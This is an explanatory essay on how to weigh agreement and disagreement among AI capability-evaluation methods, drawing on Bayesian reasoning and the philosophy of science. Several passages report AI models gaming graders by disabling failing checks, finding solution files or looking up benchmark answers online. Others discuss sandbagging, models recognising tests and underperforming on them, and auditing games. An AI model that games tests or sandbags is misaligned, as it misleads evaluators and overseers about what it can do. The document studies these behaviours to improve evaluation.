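# How to interpret disagreement among independent methods for evaluating AI model capabilities

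## How are model capabilities measured, and how does each method go wrong?

Capability evaluation means finding out what an artificial intelligence model can do. Developers evaluate a model before deciding whether to release it, regulators want to know whether it could help someone do serious harm, and companies want to know whether it can take over part of their work. Most of these models are large language models, which learn from very large collections of text and can answer questions, write programs and operate other software.

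Evaluators measure a model's capabilities in several ways. They ask it exam questions, give it long practical tasks, train it further, inspect its internal workings, or test how well volunteers perform when using it. These methods often produce discordant results, which support different answers to the same question. For example, a model may pass an exam in a subject but fail at a day's work in it. Official guidance gives limited help with such cases. *Best Practice* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is the joint work of nine countries and the European Union. It covers how to run automated tests but not how to interpret the results.

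### Capability and performance

Capability means what a model can do under some realistic way of using or adapting it, while performance is what the model did in one particular test. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition from philosophy, in which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". This condition only sets aside cases in which the model was doing something else, such as declining to answer, so it doesn't require the model to have intentions.

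A 2025 dispute over the Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows why the distinction matters. The player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 127 for seven disks and 8,191 for thirteen. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) asked reasoning models (language models that write out long working before they answer) to list every move. Success began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which the paper interpreted as a limit on reasoning. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) objected that the models had to work in text alone, without tools.

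Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, then ran the same puzzles both ways. One of the models they tested was DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that much stronger systems have since overtaken. When they asked it directly for the moves, it solved the seven-disk puzzle in all five runs but never solved the puzzles with nine, eleven or thirteen disks. When they asked it to write a Python program instead, and ran the program on a computer, it solved all four puzzles in every run. In Carro and colleagues' terms, the evaluated subject stayed the same and only its operational context changed.

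The first result reflected a real weakness, but it did not prove that the model could not solve large Hanoi puzzles. Song and colleagues blame the limit on output length, but Shojaee's team found that with eight disks, models typically went wrong at about move 40 of 255, long before they reached that limit. In the later experiment, DeepSeek-R1 still solved no nine-disk puzzle when it could spread its answer over several outputs, or when it had to trace the steps of a program itself. It seems that the model could produce a method for generating the moves but could not carry out hundreds of them without a mistake. It may have remembered the program rather than worked it out, because Hanoi is a standard beginner's programming exercise. But anyone who can use the model can also run Python, so for most practical purposes the score with the tool is the relevant measure of capability.

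### The methods and their usual errors

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers or a fixed rule for marking them. The evaluator records the share that the model gets right. Benchmarks are cheap and easy to repeat, but they usually overstate a model's capabilities. One cause is contamination, which means the questions were in the model's training text, so it can recall the answers. Another is that test questions differ from real tasks. Carro and colleagues point out that multiple-choice questions rarely resemble the open-ended, interactive way in which people use real systems, and a model that guesses among four options will get a quarter of them right on average. The International Network also warns that evaluators who decide to grade by machine tend to drift towards testing whatever a machine can grade, at the expense of the construct, the property they set out to measure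 (skill at repairing software, say). Benchmarks can also understate capabilities when a model misreads the instructions, puts a right answer in the wrong format, or refuses a question it could have answered.

Long practical tasks close some of that distance. The evaluator gives the model a job, such as fixing a fault in a large program, along with a harness, the software that supplies the model with tools, memory and instructions. The model works through many steps, and the evaluator checks the end state. These tasks usually understate capability, because one mistake can make the whole attempt fail. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time, and never recovers from a mistake, will finish a fifty-step task only 36% of the time. A failed attempt also doesn't show which step was too hard. To find out, *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text,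 compares the model's score on a step when evaluators supply correct results for the earlier steps, false results, or none. If the score rises sharply with correct results, the weakness lies in an earlier step.

Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance through prompting, tools or fine-tuning. In its simplest form, evaluators reword the instructions, add worked examples, or allow more reasoning or more attempts, and see how the score changes. Their best score is a lower bound on the model's capability, since another prompt might do better. Falling short of the capability for this reason is called under-elicitation, and it is always a risk with this method.

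Searching for a good prompt can also inflate a score. If forty prompts each have a true success rate of 50%, the best of them will still score about 65% on a set of fifty questions by luck. The Network considers this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and recommends splitting the questions into three separate sets. Evaluators look closely at two to five questions, tune their prompts on 70–80%, and report results only on the remaining 20–30%, which they have not looked at before. Keeping the sets separate matters much more than the exact proportions, which are a rule of thumb.

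Fine-tuning on demonstrations changes the model itself. Evaluators train the model further on examples of the task done well, then compare its scores on new tasks before and after. This can remove obstacles that prompting can't, such as trained refusals or sandbagging, in which a model performs below its capability, either deliberately or because someone trained it to. If a few dozen examples raise the scores a lot, the model probably had the skill already, but training on many thousands may have taught it the skill. The method therefore tends to overstate what the original model could do, although poor demonstrations or too little training will make it understate this. Overstatement matters less when a developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), because anyone can then fine-tune the model, and a skill that cheap training adds is part of its capability by the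 definition above.

A probe is a simple classifier that learns to detect some property from a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text. To build one, evaluators gather examples with and without the property, such as honest and deceptive answers, record the activations for each, fit the classifier, and test it on examples it has not seen. The test measures how well the activations separate the two groups, but it does not show the model performing the task being evaluated. Even when the separation is good, the model may never use the information, or the classifier may have learned to detect something that merely accompanies the property, such as a difference in topic. Probes can also miss information that the model holds in a form too complicated for a simple classifier.

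A transcript is the full record of a run, including the instructions, the model's text, its tool calls and their results. The Network advises evaluators to read transcripts, especially those of failed and odd-looking runs, because average scores hide misread instructions, formatting errors and quiet refusals. Transcripts also reveal poor work that good scores hide. *From Proof to Program* (2025) reports that access to tools such as a code interpreter raised models' final accuracy by up to 19.3 percentage points while their written reasoning grew shallower.

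Transcripts can mislead because a plausible account of a run may be false. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) tested this with interventions across six models and five benchmarks of reasoning about images. In many runs, the model called a tool but made no real use of the result, and a minority of well-conducted runs accounted for most of the gain in accuracy. Someone who read only the text would have seen a tool call followed by a correct answer, and would naturally have credited the tool call for the answer. Transcript readers are generally more likely to overstate the skill behind a success than to understate it.

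In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to do a task with or without AI help (the comparison group might have only an internet search) and compare how well the two groups do. Carro and colleagues leave such trials out of their framework because the trials measure the effect of a system in use, not the system itself. Uplift trials still belong here because evaluators often want to know mainly what a model would let people do. They usually understate a model's capability, since participants may be new to the model, short of time, or unable to tell its good advice from its bad. The groups are also often small. A trial with twenty people in each group has less than a one-in-three chance of detecting a rise in success from 20% to 40%. Trials can also overstate capability if the organisers coach the participants or set a task much tidier than the real one.

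Expert judgement is used when a task has no answer key. Specialists read the model's output, or work with the model for a time, and rate it. I know of no consistent direction to their errors. An expert who can't try out the model's advice may rate it too generously because it is fluently written, while one who sees a few clumsy sessions may dismiss the model as incapable.

Carro and colleagues list several known biases. Presentation order sways both human and AI raters, AI judges favour their own output, and people who designed a test may see what they expected in the answers. Outside raters help with the last bias. The Network asks evaluators who use AI judges to check a representative sample of the AI's marks against human marks.

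### Why a success counts for more than a failure

A model has a capability if it can do the task reliably in at least one realistic set-up. Genuine, repeatable success in one set-up is enough to show this. A failure rules out only the set-up tested, and the model may succeed in another, as DeepSeek-R1 did once it could run code.

Failures are still evidence that a model can't do a task, and the evidence gets stronger as they accumulate. Five failures in five attempts are compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with a true success rate as high as 45%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses 128 attempts, and if all of them fail, the upper limit falls to about 2.3%. It bases its threshold for treating a task as out of reach on that figure. But a model with a true success rate of 2% would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts, which matters wherever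 attempts are easy to check.

Repeating a test doesn't correct a fault that every attempt shares. Song and colleagues tested four models on Checker Jumping, another of the puzzles they used, at six sizes under four set-ups, with five attempts at each combination. All 480 attempts failed. This is strong evidence about those set-ups, but a misleading instruction or a scoring mistake would have spoiled all 480 attempts, and the models might have done better with a different prompt.

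A middling score can mix tasks that a model never solves with tasks that it solves only sometimes. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) separates these failures with a ceiling, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once, and a floor, the share that it solves every time. Suppose two models try ten tasks, with four attempts at each. One solves six tasks on every attempt and never solves the other four, so its ceiling and floor are both 60%. The other solves nine tasks on some attempts but none on all four, so its ceiling is 90% and its floor is zero. The second model could still match the first's average of 24 successes in 40 attempts. The ceiling may matter most when evaluating a dangerous skill, while an employer who wants dependable work will look at the floor.

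The asymmetry holds only for genuine successes, and some are not. The clearest example is a leaked answer, where the model recalls a solution that it could not have worked out. Evaluators can test for this by asking new questions of the same kind, because a model that relied on memory should do worse on them.

A second exception occurs when models exploit the grader. The Network describes models that searched for benchmark answers online, disabled the checks that their code was failing, or found solution files left in the test environment. These runs pass without showing the skill the test was meant to measure, though they may show a different and worrying one. Evaluators can cut off internet access where the task does not need it, isolate the test environment, and scan the transcripts for cheating.

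Fine-tuning that teaches the task is harder to spot, because the model really can do the task afterwards. The mistake is to conclude that it could do so before. One check is to give the same training to a weaker model known to lack the skill. If the weaker model improves just as much, the training probably taught the skill.

Evaluators therefore need to check how the model achieved a high score, or how hard anyone tried to elicit better performance if the score was low. The table gives the more common direction of error for each method, though any of them can err in the other direction.

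| Method | What evaluators observe | Usual error | Common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Share of correct answers | Overstates | Leaked answers; questions unlike real work |
| Long practical tasks | Whether the finished job passes a check | Understates | One slip sinks the attempt; weak harness |
| Prompting for best performance | Best score after a search | Understates | The search stops too early |
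| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | Scores before and after training | Overstates the original model | Training teaches the task |
| Probes | How well activations separate two groups | Overstates | The model holds information it does not use |
| Reading of transcripts | The steps of a run | Overstates | The visible steps did not produce the answer |
| Uplift trials | Difference between people with and without AI help | Understates | Unpractised users; small groups |
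| Expert judgement | Ratings by specialists | No fixed direction | Fluent text; too few sessions |

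## When does agreement between methods add evidence?

Every method in the table above can err, so evaluators who want to be surer of a result often try a second one. Suppose a model passes a written test on computer security and also breaks into a practice network. The test questions may have leaked, and the practice network may have had an unintended security hole. But these faults are unrelated, so it is unlikely that both occurred and led to the same wrong conclusion. The simpler explanation is that the model can break into networks of that kind.

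Philosophers of science call this the argument from coincidence, or the no-miracles argument. Their usual example is Jean Perrin's early twentieth-century comparison of the values that very different experiments gave for Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of any substance. The values agreed, and Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, quote the philosopher Wesley Salmon's verdict that such agreement would be miraculous if matter did not consist of atoms and molecules. Evaluators reason in the same way when they use several methods with different weaknesses to answer one question, a practice usually called triangulation.

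The argument holds only to the extent that the methods' faults are unrelated. We can use probability theory to define "unrelated" precisely and to work out how much evidence agreement adds when the faults are partly related.

### Agreement in numbers

An evaluator starts with some probability that the model has the capability, called the prior, and each new result should move it. How far depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is if the model has the capability than if it lacks it. Bayes' rule is easiest to state in odds:

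odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

With two results, the evaluator can multiply by one ratio and then by the other, provided that the methods are conditionally independent. This means that, given the truth about the capability, one method's result does not change the probability of the other's. Write H for "the model has the capability" and E₁ and E₂ for the results. Then

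P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H)

and the same equation must hold when H is false. Stegenga and Menon prove that if both equations hold, and each result favours H by itself, the two results together always favour H more than either does alone.

The results can be correlated overall and still meet the condition, because good methods respond to the same capability and so tend to agree. The condition requires that nothing else makes them agree. Methods also don't count equally in the calculation, as they would in a vote, because one with a likelihood ratio close to one barely changes the odds, whichever conclusion it supports.

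Suppose that 200 of 1,000 models have a capability, a prior of 20%, and that two methods each give a positive result for 80% of the models that have it (the hit rate) and 20% of those that lack it (the false-alarm rate). A positive then has a likelihood ratio of 4. The first method flags 160 of the 200 capable models and 160 of the 800 incapable ones, so a model it flags has a 50% chance of having the capability. If the methods are independent, the second flags 128 of the 160 capable models and 32 of the 160 incapable ones that the first flagged. A model with two positives therefore has an 80% chance of having the capability (128 of 160).

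Now suppose the methods share a fault, so that when a model lacks the capability, there is a 10% chance that leaked test items make both methods report success. Each method's total false-alarm rate stays at 20%, so checking the methods one at a time would not reveal the fault. Among the 800 incapable models, the leak produces 80 double false alarms. Each method produces another 80 false alarms among the remaining 720 models, and about 9 of these coincide by chance. About 89 incapable models therefore get two positives, up from 32, and the probability that a model with two positives is capable falls from 80% to 59% (128 in 217). The second positive now multiplies the odds of capability by 1.44 instead of 4.

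Smaller leaks also weaken the evidence from agreement, and adding more methods doesn't fix this if the leak affects all of them. The table extends the example to four methods with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate. Each entry is the probability that the model has the capability, given that every method used so far has returned a positive.

| Chance of a leak that reaches every method | One positive | Two positives | Three positives | Four positives |
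|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 80% | 94% | 98% |
| 2% | 50% | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 5% | 50% | 68% | 70% | 67% |
| 10% | 50% | 59% | 56% | 51% |

In the bottom row, a third positive lowers the probability because, past a certain point, perfect agreement is better evidence of a leak than of the capability. A capable model passes each test 80% of the time, so it passes all four only 41% of the time, whereas a leak produces four passes every time.

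A shared fault also changes how to interpret a disagreement. If methods of this quality are independent, one positive and one negative result cancel out and leave the probability at 20%, where it started. With the 10% leak, the same results raise it to 31%. A leak would have made both results positive, so the negative result rules it out and makes the positive result more credible.

### Different materials do not guarantee independence

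Many philosophers have judged whether two methods are independent by comparing the materials, assumptions or theories they use. Ian Hacking, for instance, argued that we can trust a feature that shows up under several kinds of microscope, because the instruments rely on unrelated physical processes. Stegenga and Menon call this kind of independence "ontic". They argue that it is hard to establish and isn't enough even when it holds.

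Their first case is the mesosome, a structure that biologists in the 1950s and 1960s believed they had found inside bacteria. Philip Fitz-James saw it after preserving the cells in several ways, and under both electron and light microscopes. Other researchers purified mesosomes and tested them in several species. Most scientists now think that preparing the samples created the structure. Although the microscopes differed, the evidence from all of them depended on the same preparation technique.

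A shared step of this kind weakens the evidence without making the conclusion false. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty argued that DNA was the substance that could turn one type of bacterium into another. They had six kinds of evidence, including chemical composition, molecular weight and the effects of different enzymes. Critics pointed out that all six came from the same purified extract, which could have contained up to 5% protein without the tests of the day detecting it, and they suspected that this protein caused the change. Their criticism of the evidence was fair, even though Avery's team was right about DNA.

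In both cases, someone who traced how the evidence was produced could in principle have found the common step. Stegenga and Menon argue that agreement can mislead even when the methods share no step. They imagine a detective with a list of suspects, half of them from La Jolla, California. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Of the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood, while among the others both figures are 40%. Either clue alone therefore raises the chance that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both features, against 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the chance to one in three. The hair and blood tests share no equipment or theory, but their results are dependent because of how the two features overlap among the suspects.

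Stegenga and Menon admit that the example is contrived, and they don't claim that such cases are common in science. But it shows that an evaluator has to consider the model being tested as well as the methods. For example, a model that had memorised the public code of a popular software library would do well on both a quiz about the library and a long task of repairing it, even though the two tests look very different.

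In *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena*, Kuorikoski and Marchionni (2016) offer a more practical criterion, which they call reliability independence, following the philosopher Jonah Schupbach. Methods meet it when they don't share systematic errors or biases. How independent two methods are depends on the question being asked. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks oxygen in the blood, while magnetoencephalography (MEG) tracks the electrical currents that neurons produce. The two methods provide fairly independent evidence about which area of the brain is active, but much less independent evidence about what the area does, because researchers who use either one to answer that question rely on the same assumptions about where mental functions are located. Similarly, two hacking tests might be good independent evidence that a model can attack an undefended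 practice network, but they would be poor independent evidence that it could attack a real company if both leave out the staff who would try to stop it.

The two pairs of philosophers disagree about how much anyone can know about independence. Stegenga and Menon think experimenters can seldom establish that the equations hold. Kuorikoski and Marchionni reply that independence comes in degrees and that scientists can investigate it in each case by testing their methods on something they already understand. By their account, brain researchers came to trust fMRI after experimenters stimulated a macaque's brain directly and saw the images respond, even though they did not yet have a complete theory of the signal.

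AI evaluators can run a similar check by applying both methods to models known to lack the skill and seeing whether the false alarms fall on the same models more often than the separate rates predict. In the worked example, chance alone gives 32 double false alarms among 800 incapable models, and the leak raises this to 89. But few evaluators have 800 models to test. With twenty, the expected numbers would be about one and two, too close to tell apart. Kuorikoski and Marchionni's approach therefore works best for faults that evaluators already suspect and can test for directly. Stegenga and Menon's worry still applies to unsuspected faults.

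Suspicions about what else could explain a result are a good guide to choosing a second method. Schupbach's example is Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid. Seeing the same motion in pollen from a different plant rules out a peculiarity of the first pollen, but not a vital force in all pollen or something in the liquid. Lehtinen similarly argues in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* that a repeated result adds confidence by showing that it doesn't depend on an assumption that might have been producing it. Dropping an assumption that everyone already thought was irrelevant adds almost nothing. For example, rewording a benchmark's instructions is a good test of whether the model misread them, but it doesn't help show whether the answers leaked.

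### When varied evidence confirms less

An evaluator with time for one more test can repeat the first method or try a different one. The variety-of-evidence thesis holds that, other things being equal, more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) identifies exceptions to this thesis.

In their model, an instrument is either perfectly reliable or useless, and the investigator doesn't know which. A useless instrument gives positives at random, with a fixed probability. In one example, the hypothesis starts with a 50% probability, each instrument has only a 20% chance of being reliable, and a useless one gives a positive 20% of the time. Two positives from the same instrument raise the hypothesis's probability to 80%, while two from independent instruments raise it to only 77%.

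This is because the second report is also evidence about whether the instrument works. A useless instrument would give two positives in a row only 4% of the time, so a repeated positive suggests that the instrument is reliable, which makes both reports more believable. Separate instruments have each given only one report. If r is the chance that an instrument is reliable and a is the chance that a useless one gives a positive, repeating the test with the same instrument is better than using a second one whenever (1 − a)(1 − r) is greater than one half. This can happen only when the instrument is more likely to be useless than reliable.

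This result depends heavily on the assumption that unreliable instruments err at random, but a leaked benchmark or a lenient grader makes the same mistake each time. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, changed the model so that unreliable sources are systematically biased, and found that two fully independent sources did better than one source used twice. When he allowed sources to be partly independent, exceptions returned, but only if the sources were at least 82% likely to be unreliable.

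Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, then found exceptions with much more reliable sources. They considered investigators who vary which consequence of the hypothesis they test, as well as which source reports on it. In an AI evaluation, varying the consequence would mean giving the model a different task but keeping the same grader. Suppose the grader has a 75% chance of being reliable. If it is unreliable, there is a 33% chance that it passes every answer and a 67% chance that it fails every answer. The tasks are hard, so a capable model succeeds on 33% of them and an incapable one on 1%.

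Starting from 50%, one pass raises the probability that the model is capable to 79%. If the same grader marks the same work again, it will give the same verdict, so the probability stays at 79%. But a second pass on a different task lowers the probability to 67%. Even a capable model would fail most of these tasks, so two passes suggest that the grader passes everything. The probability that it does starts at 8%, rises to 39% after the first pass, and reaches 67% after the second.

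Claveau and Grenier compared one consequence with two fully independent ones and found that such reversals could happen only if the consequence was less likely to occur when the hypothesis was true than to be absent when it was false. Very hard tasks meet this condition, because capable models often fail them and incapable models almost always do. The reversal occurred in 28% of the possible settings of their model when one source reported on both consequences, and in 18% when the sources were independent. Nobody knows how often real cases match these settings, so the percentages are not probabilities. Fully independent sources always gave more confirmation than a fully shared source. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

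Later work has narrowed the exceptions. Landes (2021), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, shows that Claveau's counter-examples disappear under a different measure of partial independence. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* presents a model in which reliable instruments sometimes make random mistakes and biased ones don't always follow their bias. The thesis still fails in this model, but in a considerably smaller range of cases.

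The exceptions give evaluators little reason to prefer repetition, because a bad source in AI evaluation is more likely to be biased than random, and full independence helps when sources are biased. The exceptions are more useful as a warning that when a model passes several tasks that even capable models usually fail, the evaluator should check the grader before drawing a conclusion about the model.

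### Faults that AI evaluations share

The model itself can be the common source of error. If it recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently, this can affect every method that relies on its behaviour. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) asked models to tell which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which from real use. The score was the chance of rating a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, since overtaken by newer models, scored 83%, while the human comparison group scored 92%. Both people and models found tests easier to spot in transcripts of a model using tools to carry out a task than in ordinary chat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests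 from real use.

A model that recognises a test may underperform on it, but it might equally do better. If recognition does lead to sandbagging, failures on different tests will be correlated. In the worked example, suppose that a model with the capability has a 10% chance of recognising both tests and underperforming on both, while each method's total miss rate stays at 20%. If the methods were independent, two failures would leave a 1.5% chance that the model has the capability. With the shared fault, the chance is 4.2%, nearly three times as high. That may be too high if the capability is dangerous.

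Another benchmark or long task would do little to reduce this doubt, because the model could recognise that as a test too. Fine-tuning is a better choice because it can sometimes remove sandbagging. A probe is also useful because it doesn't depend on the model's answers. However, internal signs of ability have conflicted with low scores in auditing games, where one team hides a model's capability and another tries to find it.

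Graders can share faults as well. Evaluators often use language models to mark open-ended answers, and may use several so that one model's mistake doesn't decide the result. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-option test, models that chose among the wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. Upgrading every grader on a panel may therefore improve each one but make their agreement weaker evidence. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges also favour models that resemble them, so a panel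 of similar judges may be biased toward the same models.

Suppose each of three graders wrongly passes 20% of bad answers. If their mistakes are independent, all three will pass the same bad answer less than 1% of the time. If one bad answer in ten is of a kind that fools all of them, that rate rises to about 10%, even though each grader's error rate is still 20%. How often the graders agree won't reveal these shared mistakes, but comparing a sample of their marks with human marks might, as long as the same answers don't also fool the people.

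Finally, different methods often use the same test items, because good questions are expensive to write. An evaluator might prompt a model on a set of questions, fine-tune it on some of them, and train a probe to detect when its answers are right. An error in the answer key would then affect all three methods by distorting the prompted score, teaching the model wrong answers during fine-tuning, and mislabeling the probe's training examples. Like Avery's purified extract, the questions are a possible source of shared error.

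A check by Epoch AI, a research organisation, shows what agreement on the same questions can and can't establish. Epoch ran one leading model from each of eight developers on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and compared the results with published scores. Seven of the published scores came from the developers, and the eighth came from an outside evaluator whose result the developer had endorsed. The scores differed by less than three percentage points for every model, and none of the differences was statistically significant. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the published score was 85.7% and Epoch's was 84.5%.

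A developer could have overstated a single model's score by about four points without the difference being statistically significant, because Epoch's standard errors were between 2 and 3.2 points. Across all the models, though, the published scores averaged only 0.7 points higher than Epoch's, so any widespread exaggeration was probably small. Epoch also found no evidence that developers had inflated their scores by sampling many answers and submitting the most common one.

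This is agreement by repetition, because Epoch and the developers gave the same models the same questions and marked the answers with the same key. If ten of the 198 answers in the key were wrong, a model that answered those questions correctly would lose about five percentage points in both sets of results. If a model had seen the questions in training, both of its scores would be too high. The agreement is good evidence that the developers reported their scores accurately, but it isn't evidence about whether GPQA measures scientific ability.

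Astronomers faced a similar limitation with the first image of a black hole, published in 2019. Eight radio telescopes worked together as a single instrument, and no other instrument could produce a comparable image. The data were so sparse that a very large number of images fit them. Doboszewski and Elder (2024), in *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope*, argue that the image is still reliable because a range of data-analysis methods produced much the same result. They distinguish this from confirmation by another group with a different instrument. AI evaluators can usually get the equivalent of such confirmation by asking specialists to work out the answers again without seeing the key, or by writing new questions of the same kind.

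## If one method is reliable, is there any point in using others?

A second method takes time and money, and some philosophers of science think most of this effort is wasted. Someone with an accurate thermometer doesn't ask the people in the room to guess the temperature, and wouldn't correct the reading if their guesses differed. Likewise, an evaluator with one good test might do better to ignore the poor ones.

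The philosopher Robert Hudson defended this view in *Mesosomes* (1999) and at book length in *Seeing Things* (2014). He argues, roughly, that if scientists know a method is reliable, its result already justifies their conclusion, and that they gain nothing when a method of unknown reliability gives the same result. He concludes that they should improve and check their best method instead of collecting agreement from other methods.

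### Hudson's alternative

Hudson calls his account "reliable process reasoning". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology*, scientists who reason this way trust data to the extent that they have reason to think the process that produced it represents the world faithfully. Jacob Stegenga's review of *Seeing Things* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a stricter version, in which scientists draw their conclusion from the single most reliable method they have. Hudson writes that the less reliable methods "can be simply and safely ignored".

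He does allow other evidence a supporting role, in what he calls targeted testing. When the data fit several hypotheses, scientists look for independent evidence that one of their methods works, and then accept that method's result. The philosopher Kent Staley makes a similar distinction between first-order evidence, which bears on a hypothesis, and second-order evidence, which supports the claim that something else is evidence. Suppose a model fails a set of programming tasks, and the evaluators then find that experienced programmers can solve them all. The programmers' success isn't by itself evidence about the model, but it shows that the tasks are possible, which makes the model's failure more informative.

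Hudson's main objection to counting agreement is that the idea of independence "lacks clarity". Lisciandra (2014) notes in *Robustness analysis versus reliable process reasoning* that Hudson considers the attempts to formalise the argument unsuccessful. One such attempt is Elliott Sober's proof, similar to Stegenga and Menon's, that two independent witnesses who agree are better than one. Hudson objects that on Sober's assumptions a witness's report would also be independent of itself, so hearing one person twice would be as good as hearing two people.

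Stegenga explains the mistake in his review. Suppose a witness reports a robbery 80% of the time when one has happened. Once we know that she has reported it, the chance that she reported it is 100%, so her report is not independent of itself. But if the robbery happened, the chance that an equally good second witness reports it is still 80%. Sober's proof therefore still holds. Hudson's broader complaint still has some merit, because independence is hard to confirm in practice.

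Hudson also argues from history that scientists rely little on agreement among methods. He denies that even Perrin relied on it, although Perrin said he had. Hudson (2007), in *Model-Independence vs. Robustness*, makes a similar case about the search for dark matter, where he thinks one group improved on arguments from agreement by not relying on a particular model. *Robustness and dark matter observation* takes a milder view, concluding that such arguments have limited scope in that field but can still raise physicists' confidence about the properties of specific models.

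### The mesosome dispute

The mesosome, the supposed bacterial structure from the previous section, best shows why this question matters. Electron microscopes work only in a vacuum, so bacteria need a lot of preparation. Researchers first fixed the cells with a chemical, usually osmium tetroxide. They then either embedded the cells in resin and cut very thin slices, or froze them quickly and fractured them along their membranes. Mesosomes appeared under many conditions at first, but researchers increasingly failed to find them, and by the mid-1980s most had concluded that mesosomes were artefacts.

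Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that this history counts against relying on agreement. As Sylvia Culp summarises him in *Defending Robustness* (1994), microscopists spent 15 years treating pictures of specimens prepared in various ways as evidence for the mesosome, then decided that the preparation had created it. Rasmussen also denied that they had used agreement to choose between conflicting observations. Culp thought that he had read too little of the research. She argues that the more robust body of data eventually counted against the mesosome, and that microscopists were right to reject it for that reason.

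Hudson disputed Culp's account. He argues that microbiologists believed in mesosomes for as long as they thought the preparation reliable, and stopped when experiments showed that the fixing chemicals damage membranes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also claims that they would never have believed in mesosomes if they had insisted on agreement between methods. He offers this as evidence that they didn't require agreement, but it also counts against the reasoning he attributes to them. By his account, trusting the best available process led them into a mistake that lasted about twenty years, and requiring agreement would have prevented it.

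Culp's account has a different weakness. Some observations supported the existence of the mesosome and others didn't, so she needs a way to measure which body of data was more robust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody has produced such a measure. Counting the techniques on each side wouldn't work, since many of them shared the same fixing step.

The sources even disagree about how varied the evidence for mesosomes was. Stegenga and Menon say that researchers saw mesosomes under light microscopes and purified them from cells. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that only electron microscopes could show them and that nobody isolated them. If the encyclopedia is right, there was much less agreement between different methods than Rasmussen's argument requires.

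Hudson is probably right that experiments on the preparation itself were decisive, but these experiments also required a comparison. One paper Hudson cites, by Higgins, Tsien and Daneo-Moore (1976), is about mesosomes in fixed and unfixed cells. To find out whether fixing creates a structure, researchers have to look at unfixed cells, which requires another way of preparing them. An evaluator who suspects that a harness is causing a model to fail similarly has to run the model in a different harness.

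### Reliability comes in degrees

Hudson's argument is most convincing if a method is, in his words, "either reliable or not". Stegenga objects in a review that few sciences have one gold-standard method surrounded by others that are little better than palm reading. In the review's hypothetical example, a small randomised trial finds that a drug cuts the risk of death by 2%, but ten large case-control studies, which compare people who had an outcome with people who didn't, find that it raises the risk by 1%. Many researchers consider trials the better method, but a doctor who looked only at the trial would be ignoring a lot of evidence. A purist could reply that the ten studies might share a bias, for example if doctors tended to give the drug to sicker patients. The studies would then be much weaker evidence than ten independent ones, but they would usually still be some evidence.

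Even a very reliable method doesn't always justify belief by itself. Suppose a test for a dangerous skill is right 95% of the time, whether or not a model has the skill, and only 2% of models have it. A model that tests positive has only a 28% chance of having the skill, because false positives from the many models without it outnumber the true positives. If a second, independent test that is right only 80% of the time is also positive, the chance rises to 61%.

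Whether agreement from an unproven method adds anything depends on what evaluators know about it. If they know the method is useless, Hudson is right that its agreement adds nothing. *Vindicating methodological triangulation* (Heesen, Bright and Zucker, 2016) gives the example of someone who has worked out that 2 + 2 = 4 and then meets a person who answers "four" to every sum. But evaluators often don't know how good a method is. Suppose they think it has a 50% chance of being right 80% of the time and a 50% chance of being no better than a coin toss. On average, it would then give a positive result for 65% of capable models and 35% of incapable ones. A positive result would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, enough to raise the probability that a model is capable from 50% to 65%.

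That may still be too low for an evaluator to accept the conclusion. Lehtinen distinguishes between incremental confirmation, which makes a claim more probable, and absolute confirmation, which makes it probable enough to pass some threshold. He thinks many criticisms of robustness would be fair if its defenders claimed absolute confirmation, but that it offers only the incremental kind.

### How does anyone know that a method is reliable?

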